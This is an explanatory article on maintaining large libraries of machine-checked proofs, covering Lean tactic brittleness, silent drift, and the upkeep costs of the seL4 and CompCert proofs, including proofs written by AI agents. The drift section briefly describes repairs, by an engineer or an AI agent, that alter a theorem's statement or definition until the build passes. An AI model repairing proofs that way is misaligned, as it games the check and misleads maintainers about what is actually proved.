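# Maintaining Large Libraries of Machine-Checked Proofs, Including Those Written by AI

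## What a library of machine-checked proofs is and how its proofs break

A machine-checked proof is written in a formal language precise enough for a computer program to verify every step. Mathematicians write such proofs to establish theorems, and engineers write them to show that software, such as a compiler or the core of an operating system, meets its specification. Both groups use programs called proof assistants. The most widely used are Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq). For decades, people slowly wrote nearly all of these proofs by hand. In 2026, AI systems wrote Lean libraries containing millions of lines, with little or no line-by-line human review.

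A finished proof usually needs more work later, because the things it depends on change. Programmers restructure the software it describes, library authors improve the definitions it uses, and the proof assistant moves to a new version. After each change, someone has to rerun the old proofs and fix those that fail. According to the blog post *Proof maintenance*, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport coined that phrase for producing variations of a proof over time. He advised splitting a proof into a hierarchy of sub-proofs, down to steps that take two or three lines, so that a reader can see which parts a new version of the theorem affects. Mathematicians working on paper can do this maintenance informally or skip it, but they cannot skip it in a proof assistant, where a proof that no longer passes the check is an error.

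The worry is nearly as old as program verification. *QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the engineering of verified software, traces it to a 1977 critique by DeMillo and colleagues, who saw the constant change of real programs as a barrier to verifying them. AI changes the problem because it can produce proofs far faster than people can read them. It is an open question whether libraries written that way can keep working and remain trustworthy as everything they depend on changes.

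### Definitions, statements, proofs and the kernel

A few lines of Lean show the parts of a library:

```lean
def twice (n : Nat) : Nat := n + n

theorem twice_add (m n : Nat) : twice (m + n) = twice m + twice n := by
  unfold twice
  omega
```

The first line defines `twice`, which takes a natural number n to n + n. The rest is a theorem named `twice_add`. Its statement, the part between the name and the `:=`, is that doubling a sum gives the same result as doubling each part and adding. The two lines after `by` are the proof script. Each is a tactic, a command that carries out one step or runs a search. `unfold twice` replaces `twice` with its definition, and `omega` is an automatic procedure for linear arithmetic on whole numbers. The goal is whatever remains to be proved at a given point.

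A lemma is a theorem used mainly to prove other theorems. A library is a large collection of definitions and theorems in files that import one another, so a result in one file can depend on thousands of results in others. Mathlib, the main mathematical library for Lean, had 1.9 million lines when *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) described its maintenance.

Running a script produces a proof term, which is the same argument written out in full in a much simpler core language. A small program inside Lean, called the kernel, checks the term against the statement. (It is unrelated to an operating system's kernel, which is itself often the subject of verification.) According to the Lean Language Reference, the kernel only checks proof terms, so a bug in a tactic does not threaten the soundness of the whole system. If `omega` produces an invalid proof term, the kernel rejects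 it. The manual *Type Checking in Lean 4* places tactics outside the trusted code, however complicated they are. Rocq has the same design. Its documentation calls this the de Bruijn criterion, which requires the trusted part to be small, whatever the size of the rest.

Comments, layout and the choice of tactics never reach the kernel, so a valid proof passes this check whether it is three clear lines or three thousand convoluted ones. People can therefore accept a proof from an AI system that they do not trust. However, passing the check doesn't show how hard the proof will be to repair later.

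### Where the changes come from

A proof about software can break when the software, its specification, the library beneath the proof, or the proof assistant changes. A library of pure mathematics has no software to verify, so its proofs break when definitions or lemmas elsewhere in the library change, or when the proof assistant is updated.

A change to software can break its proofs even if the software still behaves the same way. *Proofs Should Repair Themselves*, an essay from Galois based on industrial practice, reports that automatic tools can often re-establish a proof after a small edit. Once programmers restructure the code beyond a certain point, however, the tools usually fail, even if the software has no defect, and an expert has to rebuild the proof's internals by hand. According to the essay, this happens because most proofs mix the properties that matter with accidental facts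 about how the code is laid out.

Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, tested whether proofs still work after the program they verify is rewritten. They took 185 tasks from VERINA, a benchmark of small Lean programs with specifications, and rewrote the programs mechanically in five ways. They kept the 458 rewrites for which Lean could prove that the old and new programs return the same result on every input. Then they checked the old proofs, unchanged, against the new programs. VERINA's human authors wrote some of the proofs, and three specialised proof-writing models generated the others.

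| Change to the program | Human-written proofs that survived | Model-written proofs that survived |
|---|---|---|
| Give the whole body a temporary name | 100% | 100% |
| Move the body into a helper function | 2.2% | 10.0–25.0% |
| Swap the operands of an operation such as + | 18.2% | 54.5–60.6% |
| Invert a condition and exchange its branches | 66.7% | 87.5–100% |
| Move one branch into a helper function | 18.2% | 20.0–25.0% |

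Moving a function's body into a helper function doesn't change what the function computes, but it broke almost every human-written proof. Many proof scripts begin by unfolding the function, which used to expose its body. After the edit, unfolding exposes only a call to the helper, which the next tactic isn't set up to unfold. In the task `lastDigit`, the human-written proof stops with the message "simp made no progress".

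On the 21 to 25 tasks per model where both the model and a human had a proof, the models' proofs survived between 15.6 and 20.3 percentage points more often. This counts against the assumption that machine-written proofs must be more brittle, but the comparison is too limited to show that they are sturdier. VERINA's human-written proofs were meant only as a quality check on the benchmark, and 45 of the 46 open by unfolding the definition, which makes them vulnerable to the helper-function change. The shared tasks are also short and involve no recursion, and the models produced a valid proof on only 14 to 16% of the whole benchmark. When the helper-function changes did break a proof, the simplest fix was somewhat less likely to work on the models' proofs. A fixed edit to a single identifier repaired 58 of 85 eligible model-written proofs, compared with 51 of 54 human-written ones.

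When a specification changes, the old theorem may become false, or it may still be true but no longer be the theorem anyone wants. Someone then has to find a new argument, because renaming things will not help. Ringer and colleagues give the example of CompCert, a verified C compiler, where revising the model of computer memory required changes to specifications, automation and proofs together.

When a change in the library or the proof assistant breaks a proof, the person whose proof fails usually did not make the change and may not have heard of it. New versions of Lean appear monthly, and Mathlib changes all the time.

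### Names and definitions

The most common break happens when someone renames a lemma that a script mentions by name, and the script fails at that line. Lean allows arbitrarily complicated changes between versions, but Baanen and colleagues report that the vast majority of adjustments are renamed theorems and definitions, renamed files and superficial syntax changes. Mathlib keeps the old name working for some months after a rename, with a warning attached.

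Some proof scripts depend on automatically generated names. Rocq's tactic `intros` moves the assumptions of a theorem into the working context and generates names for them if the author supplies none. Ringer and colleagues explain that a small change to the theorem's statement can change these names, which may break any later line that mentions one of them. Authors can avoid the problem by choosing the names themselves.

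Changing a definition can break proofs in subtler ways. Suppose someone changes the definition of `twice n` from `n + n` to `2 * n`. The function is the same, and every theorem about it remains true. But suppose the library proved `twice n = n + n` by `rfl`, a tactic that succeeds when both sides compute to the same expression. That proof now fails and must be replaced, because Lean cannot compute `2 * n` to `n + n` while `n` is unknown.

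Improvements to a library can also break proofs. When Ringer asked on the Isabelle mailing list in 2022 how proofs fail in practice, Manuel Eberl, an experienced user, answered that when the content of definitions and theorems changes, it usually becomes more general. For example, a theorem may be changed to need fewer assumptions. A script that explicitly proves one of the dropped assumptions can then fail because Isabelle no longer requires that step.

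### Automation that returns a different result

The tactic `simp` simplifies a goal by rewriting it with every lemma in the library marked `@[simp]`. By convention, the left-hand side of such a lemma is the more complicated one, according to teaching notes from Imperial College London, so the lemma x + 0 = x turns `x + 0` into `x`. Someone writing a script doesn't need to know which lemmas `simp` uses, which is convenient but makes the script depend on a list that other people edit.

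Take this small proof, which uses the definition of `twice` from above (`example` is Lean's word for a theorem without a name):

```lean
example (a b : Nat) (h : twice a = b) : twice a + 0 = b := by
  simp      -- the goal is now: twice a = b
  rw [h]    -- puts b in place of twice a, which finishes the proof
```

It works. Some weeks later a contributor adds a true and useful lemma in another file:

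```lean
@[simp] theorem twice_eq (n : Nat) : twice n = n + n := rfl
```

Now `simp` removes the `+ 0` and also rewrites `twice a`, which leaves the goal `a + a = b`. The next line, `rw [h]`, fails because it is supposed to replace `twice a`, which is no longer in the goal. Lean reports the error at that line, but the cause is in another file, which the proof's author may never have opened.

Either of these versions survives the new lemma:

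```lean
example (a b : Nat) (h : twice a = b) : twice a + 0 = b := by
  simp only [Nat.add_zero]
  rw [h]

example (a b : Nat) (h : twice a = b) : twice a + 0 = b := by
  simpa using h
```

The first uses `simp only`, which rewrites with only the listed lemma, so additions to the library do not affect it. The second uses `simpa using h`, which simplifies both the goal and the assumption `h` and checks that they agree. With the new lemma, both become `a + a = b`, so they still agree.

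The Lean Language Reference's *Terminal vs Non-Terminal Positions* advises against using plain `simp` unless it closes the goal. When it does, no later step depends on its result, and a more powerful `simp` will usually still close the goal. Mathlib has an automatic check for `simp` calls that break this rule, and the check's documentation, *The "flexible" linter*, extends the rule to other tactics. It calls tactics such as `simp` flexible because they accept many kinds of goal and return results that are hard to predict, and tactics such as `rw` rigid because they need a goal of one particular shape. A proof that uses a rigid tactic after a flexible one is likely to break eventually, while the reverse order is fairly safe.

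Such a break is unpleasant to repair because the script does not record what `simp` used to produce. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gave this reason in *What does this warning mean?*, a thread that Chou opened in 2025 on the Lean community's chat site. To recover the old output, one has to run a second copy of the project with the old version of Mathlib. Software can do this too, and an AI agent with access to the project's history is no worse placed than a person, but the old version must be available and must build.

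The sturdier style, `simp only`, can still break because it lists lemmas by name, and someone may later rename one. Lean can print the list, which has five names for the manual's small example about the size of an array. Baanen and colleagues note that plain `simp` is easier to maintain in one respect, since nobody has to copy changes in the default list into each call.

Using `simp only` does not protect proofs against changes in the proof assistant either. In *simp proofs depend on order in which lemmas are tried*, Breitner (2024) describes an experiment that changed the order in which `simp` tries its lemmas. The change broke a fair number of Mathlib proofs, including some that used `simp only`. One of them rewrote with a lemma about remainders whose result matches its own starting pattern, so `simp` could in principle apply it forever. It had stopped only because of the old order. After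 repairs in 14 files, 1,163 files compiled, and Breitner guessed that a few dozen proofs were left to look at. Such breakage is useful because it exposes proofs that had worked by accident, but repairing them produces no new theorems.

### Searches that run out of time

Many tactics perform searches that need a limit, which Lean sets in heartbeats. The *Timing* section of the Lean Language Reference defines the heartbeat count as the number of small memory allocations in a thread, which varies less between machines than running time does. According to Lean's documentation of the mechanism, the figure users see is in thousands, so a limit of 200,000 heartbeats means 200 million allocations.

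A proof can exceed the limit even if nobody has edited it. Lavino (2024), in *(deterministic) timeout*, reported code that "used to run just fine" and now hit the 200,000 limit. The first reply asked whether one of the definitions involved had changed. Growth of the library alone can also push a proof over the limit. Lean constantly searches for facts about structure, such as the fact that the integers form a ring, and Baanen and colleagues explain that this search slows down as the library's hierarchy of structures grows. A proof that once finished just under the limit may therefore exceed it later.

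Raising the limit for that one theorem is a quick fix that often works, but it leaves the library slower and the underlying cause unresolved.

### Breakage and drift

All of these cases are breakage, meaning that Lean rejects a proof it used to accept and reports an error at a specific line. Breakage takes work to fix, but nobody can overlook it.

Drift occurs when edits change what a library defines or proves without anyone having decided on the change, and the proof assistant reports no error. Suppose that someone redefines `twice n` as `n + n + n` during a repair. The earlier theorem `twice_add` still passes with its statement and proof script unchanged, because tripling a sum gives the same result as tripling the parts and adding them. But the theorem is now about tripling, although its name still suggests doubling.

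The kernel cannot detect that a theorem's statement means something other than what was intended, because the proof can still be valid. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means, and Lean checks only the first. The meaning depends on the definitions and notation in the current file and in everything it imports, so a change in a distant file can alter it. Baanen and colleagues mention a slip as small as a missing `end` after someone moves code between files, which can leave extra assumptions in force over the theorems that follow. In the Isabelle discussion, Peter Lammich complained that coercions, the conversions between types that Isabelle inserts automatically, can change the meaning of a main theorem without anyone noticing.

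More theorems about a definition make drift harder. A one-line theorem that `twice 3 = 6` would have exposed the tripling at once. Ringer and colleagues report Freek Wiedijk's related argument that a library with fewer definitions per proof deserves more trust, because proofs of the relevant properties are evidence that a definition is the right one.

Repairing a broken proof can cause drift. When a proof fails, one can find a new proof of the old statement, or change the statement or a definition until some proof goes through. Both remove the error message, so if a clean build is the only goal, either counts as a successful repair, whether an engineer or an AI agent makes it.

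### Counting breakages

Moving a project to a newer version of the proof assistant, or of a library it uses, is called a bump. If a library has N proofs and each has a chance p of breaking directly at a bump, the expected number of direct breakages is N × p. The total also includes proofs that fail only because something they use has failed.

The second group can be much larger than the first. Suppose a library has 100,000 proofs, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking, and each depends, directly or indirectly, on 1,000 earlier proofs. Then about 100,000 × 0.001 = 100 proofs break directly. If breakages are independent, the chance that a proof is sound in itself but depends on at least one broken proof is 0.999 × (1 − 0.999^1000), or about 63%. So 100 broken proofs could block about 63,000 others.

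Most of those 63,000 need no repair. A later proof uses only the statement of an earlier lemma, so once the lemma has a working proof again, with its statement unchanged, the later proof works too. But maintainers have to make the repairs in order. Baanen and colleagues point out that Lean can compile a file only after it has fully checked every file it imports, so maintainers can't see the errors in a file until they have dealt with those in its imports. Each round of repairs also takes machine time, and Ringer and colleagues say that rechecking a large project can take from tens of minutes to several days.

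Assuming that proofs break independently is crude, because one renamed lemma may break three hundred proofs at once. A script can fix all of those in seconds with the same substitution, while repairing the proofs broken by a single changed definition may take an expert a week. The number of breakages is therefore a poor guide to how much work a bump takes, but it does show how the burden grows. At the same p, a library of a million proofs has 1,000 direct breakages per bump, or 12,000 a year with monthly bumps. AI systems can raise N very quickly, but the number of people who can rebuild a broken proof by hand does not grow with N, and there were already too few of them when Galois made its case for automatic repair.

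## seL4: keeping an operating-system kernel's proof current

seL4 is a microkernel, an operating-system kernel that contains only the services that need full control of the hardware, such as running threads, dividing up memory and passing messages. A bug in that code can damage anything else on the machine. A group at NICTA, a research institute with Australian government funding, proved in Isabelle that seL4's C code meets its specification, and finished in July 2009. The group and its successors have kept the proof working ever since, while the kernel gained features and moved to new processors. (In this section "kernel" means seL4, not the proof-checking core of Isabelle.)

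*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) reports how much effort several changes took during the project. These figures show unusually concretely how much work it takes to maintain a proof by hand.

### The chain from specification to code

The proof relates three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification describes what each operation does from the point of view of a program running on seL4, but not how the kernel does it. The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms. A tool generates it from a prototype that the designers wrote in Haskell, a functional programming language. The third is the C code, which the designers wrote by hand so they could tune it for speed.

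A lower description refines a higher one if everything the lower one can do is something the higher one allows. With beh(X) for the set of possible behaviours of X, the team proved

beh(C code) ⊆ beh(executable specification) ⊆ beh(abstract specification)

in two separate steps. It follows that the C code never does anything the abstract specification rules out. Many later proofs can then ignore the C code altogether. For example, the proof of integrity, which means that no program can change data without permission, deals only with the abstract specification and took 7.4 person-months. The team estimated that a proof directly about the C code would have taken ten times as long. An automatic check extends the chain downwards to the compiled program, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

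To prove one refinement step, the team defined a relation between the states of the two descriptions. They then showed, for each operation, that the higher description can match whatever the lower one does from a related state. This usually works only in states that can actually occur. Access to anything in seL4 requires a capability, an unforgeable token that gives its holder the right to use a particular object. If deleting a thread could leave behind a capability pointing to the thread's old memory, an operation using that capability would read garbage where the abstract specification has a thread, and the match would fail.

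The proof therefore needs a guarantee that every capability for a thread points to memory that holds a thread. A property like this, true before and after every kernel operation, is an invariant. For invariants I₁ to Iₙ, the team has to prove for each function f and each Iₖ that

{I₁ ∧ … ∧ Iₙ} f {Iₖ}

which means that if all the invariants hold before f runs, Iₖ holds afterwards. With 200 functions and 50 invariants, that makes 10,000 facts. Most are trivial, because most functions don't touch what most invariants talk about, but each one needs a proof, and each proof may use any of the other invariants. According to Klein and colleagues, 80% of the effort on the first refinement step went into invariants and only 20% into matching the two descriptions. The second step, down to C, was much cheaper because it needed hardly any new ones.

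### What the first proof cost

At completion, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, according to *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group that did the proof. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C and left out the code that starts the machine. It contained 200,000 lines of Isabelle, about 27 for each verified line of C.

Some accounts put the effort behind seL4 at 20 person-years and others at 25. The lower figure covers only the correctness proof. Klein and colleagues break it down into 9 person-years for general tools and libraries, 0.5 for writing the two specifications, 8 for the first refinement step and 3 for the second, a total of 20.5. Designing and programming the kernel took another 2.2. The higher figure covers the whole project, including design, documentation and implementation. According to Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards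 Verified Systems*, it also includes exploratory work and models that the team didn't use in the end, which probably account for the remaining two person-years or so. Klein attributes about 12 of the 25 to verifying the kernel itself, close to the 11.5 in the later breakdown when tools and libraries are excluded.

The 11.5 figure is the more useful comparison for upkeep because the tools already exist when a change arrives, and maintainers have to redo only part of the specifications and the two refinement proofs.

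### What changes cost to re-verify

After every commit, a server reruns all the proofs and shows which ones have failed. Klein and colleagues say that they cannot give a general formula for what happens next, but they report these cases:

| Change | Work on the kernel | Work on the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | about 1 day | 2–3 days |
| New system call that runs a fixed sequence of existing calls | 1 day | under 0.25 person-months |
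| Fast path for passing messages | not given | about 5 person-months |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | several person-months | 1.5–2 person-years |
| Reply capabilities | under 5% of the code | about 1 person-year |

A local optimisation changes how the C code does something without changing the result. The abstract specification and the security proofs that rest on it stay the same, and the repair is mostly confined to the second refinement step. The team found that the effort was always low and roughly proportional to the size of the edit. The new system call also took little effort, because it combines operations that already preserve every invariant, and any sequence of such operations preserves them too.

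Adding interrupts, page tables and address spaces grew the Haskell prototype by 37% and changed 12% of its existing code. The existing invariants needed only minor adjustment, but the new data structures brought many new invariants, and each had to hold across the whole kernel, including functions that nobody had edited. In terms of the count above, a new function adds n facts to prove, while a new invariant adds one for every function.

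Reply capabilities involved much less code but were a worse surprise. When a program sends a request and waits for the answer, the kernel gives the receiver a single-use capability for replying, and deletes it after use. Before this feature was added, the kernel created and deleted capabilities only under carefully controlled conditions, which the proofs relied on. Now it also did so in the middle of message passing, so the team had to show that the conditions held on many new paths through the code. The conditions failed on some of these paths, so the team had to write special-case proofs or change the invariants, and a changed invariant has to be proved again for the entire kernel.

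The reported percentages show that verification effort does not always match the size of a change. The large feature took effort equal to 32% of the verification effort spent up to then, and the reply capabilities took 17% of the original effort. Both percentages imply a base of about five or six person-years, well short of the final total, so the two changes probably came when most of the proof finished by then was the first refinement step. Making the same changes today would also require updating the C proof and the security proofs.

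Changing the specification can take a lot of work even if the code barely changes. The abstract specification originally allowed any of several outcomes in some places. An implementation could make the outcome depend on a secret, leaking it while still meeting the specification. Before proving confidentiality, the team therefore made the specification deterministic and updated the existing proofs to match. This took 18.5 person-months, compared with 20.4 for the confidentiality proofs themselves.

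The table includes no fixes for implementation bugs, a frequent reason for changes in ordinary software, because Klein and colleagues report that the verified code doesn't need them. The team also decided not to make some changes. By 2014 the verified fast path delivered a message in 227 processor cycles, while the best unverified version needed 188. The team could in principle have verified the faster version, but saw diminishing returns in re-verifying each small gain.

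Gerwin Klein (2015) wrote on the project's mailing list that the upkeep was significant but sustainable, and that the team tried to pick changes compatible with the way seL4 works. Experimental features stayed on a separate branch, some for a long time. The table therefore shows the effort required for changes that people who knew the proof had agreed to. A project that has to accept whatever changes its users or suppliers make should expect a larger share of changes that require extensive proof work.

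### A million lines and several processors

The proof grew from 200,000 lines in 2009 to 480,000 in 2014. *Proof Robustness in the seL4® verification* (Klein and Kolanski, 2021) reports that by 2021 it had reached a million lines and covered three processor architectures. Much of this growth came from proving new properties, such as confidentiality, and from repeating old proofs for new hardware. *A Million Lines of Proof About a Moving Target* (Andronick, 2019) says that "the seL4 proof" is really a number of proofs about different versions of the kernel, which vary in processor, features and extensions.

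The original project had one processor type, one word size, one platform and one core, and it made sense to write the proofs for exactly that configuration. Each addition multiplies the combinations. *Adapting to demand* (Brecknell, 2020) describes a problem this caused later, when processor-independent proofs about threads and messages were mixed with processor-specific proofs about virtual memory. The engineers split them into a generic part and a part for each architecture. The generic part lists its assumptions about the processor, which the engineers then have to prove for each architecture. This let them share many invariant proofs, though Isabelle still has to recheck the shared proofs for every architecture.

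The Haskell prototype has also become technical debt. Brecknell says that nobody runs it any more and that it is used mainly to generate the executable specification. But its structure still shapes the first refinement proof, and engineers spend time on details that exist only because the prototype had them. In his slides, Brecknell proposes getting rid of it "eventually".

New hardware can break assumptions that no one had recognized. Proofcraft, a company that former members of the research group founded in 2021, had to deal with virtual processors and floating-point units when it extended the security proofs to AArch64, the 64-bit Arm architecture. Their contents sit in physical registers and can remain there when the kernel switches from one program to another, which could leak secrets. Ryan Barry of Proofcraft says in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) that this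 required new proof techniques. Proofcraft (2026) announced the finished confidentiality proof in August 2026, two years after the functional correctness proof and one year after the integrity proof for the same architecture.

In June 2026, Proofcraft proved functional correctness for seL4's MCS configuration on RISC-V, an open processor architecture. The port of that proof to 64-bit Arm is still to come. MCS supports mixed-criticality systems, in which, for example, a car's braking software shares a processor with less important programs. It changes the kernel's code and interface in many places, and Proofcraft calls it the largest new seL4 feature. Research papers described MCS-style scheduling in seL4 years earlier, and the kernel shipped with it as an unverified option, so the feature was apparently in use for years before it was verified.

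### Predicting the effort

In his 2015 message, Klein called predicting the effort of re-proof "a bit of a black art". His group had been trying to find a better way to predict it. *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, summarises three studies of the seL4 files and their version history.

For the first, researchers extracted the code and specification for each operation that seL4 offers to programs. The length of the executable specification correlated strongly with the length of the C code (0.95). A standard industry measure, which counts the functions that a user manual describes, correlated only weakly with code length (0.19).

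The second study compared proof length with working time. Across six proofs and three specifications, the number of lines in the finished text explained about 91% of the variation in person-weeks (R² = 0.914). Across 24 individual contributions, the total number of lines each person had changed explained 93%.

The third study asked how the size of a statement relates to the size of its proof. The researchers measured a statement by the number of different definitions it involves, and its proof by the total number of lines needed to establish it. They did this for every lemma in four parts of seL4 and in two other Isabelle projects, and found a quadratic relation in each:

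proof lines ≈ a · (statement size)² + b · (statement size) + c

At larger sizes the squared term dominates, so doubling the number of definitions roughly quadruples the amount of proof. The fit was very good (R² = 0.937) in the part of seL4 that holds the abstract invariants, but the coefficients varied widely between projects, so a manager would have to calibrate them on a similar finished project before using the formula.

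The good fit also depends on leaving out definitions that appear in a lemma's statement but not in its proof. Lemmas often mention concrete details that their proofs never use, and the relation is usually much weaker when these are counted. Nobody can identify them exactly before the proof exists, although Klein and colleagues argue that an experienced engineer could prune the irrelevant definitions in advance. The relation is much less dependable outside software. In a later study of about 200 articles in Isabelle's public archive, Blanchette and colleagues found a good fit (R² above 0.7) in only about 50, with software verification well represented among them.

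All three studies deal mainly with writing proofs for the first time, as *Provably Trustworthy Systems* says. The two laborious changes from 2014 allow a rough test of whether the studies' findings also apply to re-proof. If specifications grow in proportion to code, proofs with the square of specifications, and effort in proportion to proofs, then 37% more code should take 1.37² ≈ 1.88 times the effort, an increase of 88%. The actual increase for interrupts, page tables and address spaces was 32%, so the formula overestimates it by a factor of nearly three. For reply capabilities, at under 5% of the code, the formula predicts an increase of at most 10%, but the actual increase was 17%.

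That isn't surprising, because the formula has no term for what a change invalidates. The statement that the kernel meets its specification is almost the same size before and after reply capabilities, but the effort depends on how many existing lemmas relied on conditions that were no longer true. The second study helps here because it shows that effort follows the number of changed proof lines quite closely, but nobody knows that number at the start of a difficult change.

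### Making the proofs sturdier

Klein and Kolanski list the techniques that have helped and the limits of each. One is to use types that make bad states impossible to write down. If an identifier's type has only seven bits, the proofs need no invariant stating that identifiers fit in seven bits, and no change can make an identifier too large. But adding types means changing the proofs, and some properties are too complicated for Isabelle's types.

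Automation proves the many trivial facts about invariants. The command `crunches` takes a property and a list of functions, and tries to prove that each function preserves the property. When a function changes in a way that doesn't affect the property, the command usually succeeds again without anyone editing the script.

Proof scripts can also hide details. A proof that needs the size of a page table can cite the specific rule `PT_16_bit_def`, or it can cite `bit_sizes`, a named collection of such rules. Citing the collection lets the proof survive a change to the individual rule, whereas citing the rule ties the proof to one name, as `simp only` does in Lean. But somebody has to guess correctly which details will change. Klein and Kolanski give multicore support and mixed-criticality scheduling as examples of features that cut across the existing abstractions, and these can require a lot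 of work. Work on preventing timing leaks had a similar problem. Rob Sison of the University of New South Wales reports in the Summit abstracts that the project used to break many existing correctness proofs, until the team rethought its approach and removed the main cause.

Some of the most useful measures involve no proof. Many contributions to seL4 concern platforms that no proof covers, and these should not affect the verified code. To check this, a developer can run a test on GitHub that compares the C source before and after the change, once preprocessing has selected the code for each configuration. If the code for the verified configurations is unchanged, nothing needs to be re-proved. For other changes, the server records which version of the proofs belongs to which version of the code, so users can always get a matching pair.

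### Who pays for upkeep

Public research money paid for the original proof and its first years of maintenance. That funding ended when CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, decided to disband the Trustworthy Systems group. The seL4 Foundation, which now looks after the kernel, had to appeal for money to take over the testing machines and the maintenance of configurations, libraries and releases.

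Since then the funding has been piecemeal, and usually for new work. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre supported the AArch64 security proofs. DARPA, the US military's research agency, is paying for the port of the MCS proof to 64-bit Arm. The seL4 Foundation's *Progress on MCS verification thanks to XCalibyte donation* describes an earlier stage of MCS, for which the Foundation used its own funds and then a gift from one member company, and was still looking for money to finish. Members also pay annual fees. In *seL4 Foundation Update*, Andronick proposed rates in 2025 from 2,500 Swiss francs for the smallest companies to 100,000 for premium members, and told users that the kernel, though free, needs their support.

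Klein and Andronick both work at Proofcraft, which sells this kind of maintenance, so they have an interest in saying it is commercially viable. The fact that the proofs have stayed current for seventeen years is better evidence than their statements. The weak point is funding, because sponsors like to pay for a new platform or feature, but the existing proofs must also be kept current with each change.

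### AI and the seL4 proofs

AI agents now produce software proofs on a larger scale than the seL4 team ever attempted. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes more than three million lines of Lean about the messaging app Signal, and *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) covers security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Researchers have also used agents to verify xv6, a small teaching kernel with 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. seL4's 2009 figure of 11.5 person-years is therefore no longer a guide to the effort a first proof of a new kernel must take.

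Most published tests on seL4 ask a model to prove theorems that people have already proved. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) combines a language model with Isabelle's own automation and proves up to 77.6% of the theorems in an seL4 benchmark, well above the share that Sledgehammer, Isabelle's standard automatic prover, proves alone. Another model, trained for seL4, proved 51.67% of a different set of 660 theorems, where earlier attempts had reached 27.06%. *PROMISE* (2026) uses 223 seL4 theorems, chosen partly because people still maintain the project. The models it tested, including GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4.1, are far behind current ones, so such scores are better read as a lower bound on what current models can do.

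These tests leave out the part of maintenance that took the most work. They give the model a true statement, and the lemmas around it already work. Reply capabilities made some of the old statements false, and people had to find invariants that were true of the new kernel and still strong enough for the refinement proof. The seL4 version history contains many such cases, each with the code before and after the change and the repair that people made. Replaying them would test much more directly whether an agent could take over the maintenance.

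An agent that did so could safely change the invariants freely, because they are internal to the proof, and if it weakened one too far, the refinement proof would fail. Edits to the abstract specification are riskier because they change what the kernel is proved to do. Such edits are a normal part of the work. The first refinement step alone led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one, and about half of the 500 served only to make the proof easier. The people who made these changes could discuss each one with the kernel's designers. The security proofs would catch an edit that broke integrity or confidentiality, but someone has to read the changed specification to decide whether the rest of the kernel's behaviour is still what they want.

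## CompCert: what it costs to extend a verified compiler

CompCert is an optimising C compiler with a proof, written in Rocq, that the assembly code it produces behaves as the C source prescribes. Xavier Leroy and colleagues at Inria, a French research institute, released it in 2008, and the company AbsInt sells and supports it. According to CompCert's release history, it passed qualification in March 2026 for a flight computer in ATR 42 and 72 aircraft. The seL4 team could pick changes that suited its kernel, but a compiler's users want support for new processors, support for more of the C language, and faster compiled code, and most of these requests affect parts of the compiler that have proofs.

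### The theorem and the passes

Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009) sets out the theorem. Let S be a source program and C the compiled code. S ⇓ B means that running S produces the behaviour B: the program's inputs and outputs, and whether it stops, runs forever or "goes wrong", for example by reading past the end of an array. For all S and C, and every B that is not a case of going wrong,

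if Comp(S) = OK(C) and S ⇓ B, then C ⇓ B

The compiler may also return an error. Leroy points out that a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the theorem, so only testing can show whether it compiles the programs people care about. The theorem also doesn't cover source programs that go wrong or the speed of the compiled code.

In 2009 CompCert translated C to assembly in 14 passes, through 8 intermediate languages. Each language has a formal semantics, a mathematical definition of what its programs do. For each pass, the team proved that the output program behaves like the input program. The proofs relate the states of the two programs, as seL4's refinement proofs do. If one pass preserves behaviour from language L₁ to L₂ and the next from L₂ to L₃, the two together preserve it from L₁ to L₃, so the proofs for the individual passes combine into a proof for the whole compiler.

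The proof of a pass therefore depends on the semantics of its input and output languages, but not on how any other pass works. Someone who improves constant propagation, which computes values known at compile time, has to re-prove only that pass, as long as the semantics of the two languages don't change. In seL4, by contrast, a single new invariant had to hold in every function.

### Size and effort

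The 2009 development had 42,000 lines of Rocq, excluding comments and blank lines, and took about three person-years. The compiler made up 14% of the lines and the correctness proof 76%. Each pass needed 1,500 to 3,000 lines for its specification and proof, and all the passes shared another 10,000 lines on topics such as machine arithmetic and memory. Leroy's longer paper, *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009), gives 37,000 lines and two person-years because it covers only the later passes. Leroy's slides *Verifying a compiler* (2011) put the total at 50,000 lines and four person-years.

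The current version, 3.17, came out in February 2026. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts 149,038 lines in the 154 modules needed for x86-64 processors alone. That figure seems to include a separate library for floating-point arithmetic, so it isn't directly comparable with the 42,000. The paper estimates the accumulated work at several dozen person-years but gives no breakdown. If the estimate is roughly right, the first published version took only a small part of that work.

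Some of the later work went into keeping up with Rocq. The release notes for twelve of the sixteen versions from 3.2 in 2018 to 3.17 mention compatibility with newer versions of the proof assistant. Two older releases, 1.4.1 and 1.12.1, changed nothing functionally and existed only so that people could build CompCert with a different version of Rocq.

### Checking an answer instead of proving the algorithm

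For some steps, the team avoided proving the algorithm at all. In translation validation, an unproved component computes a result, and a small proved checker, the validator, tests that result every time the compiler runs. What the team proves about the validator is that, for all S and C,

if Validate(S, C) = true, then C preserves the behaviour of S

If the validator rejects a result, the compiler returns an error. The guarantees are as strong as those of a fully verified compiler, and this approach saves work whenever an answer is easier to check than to find.

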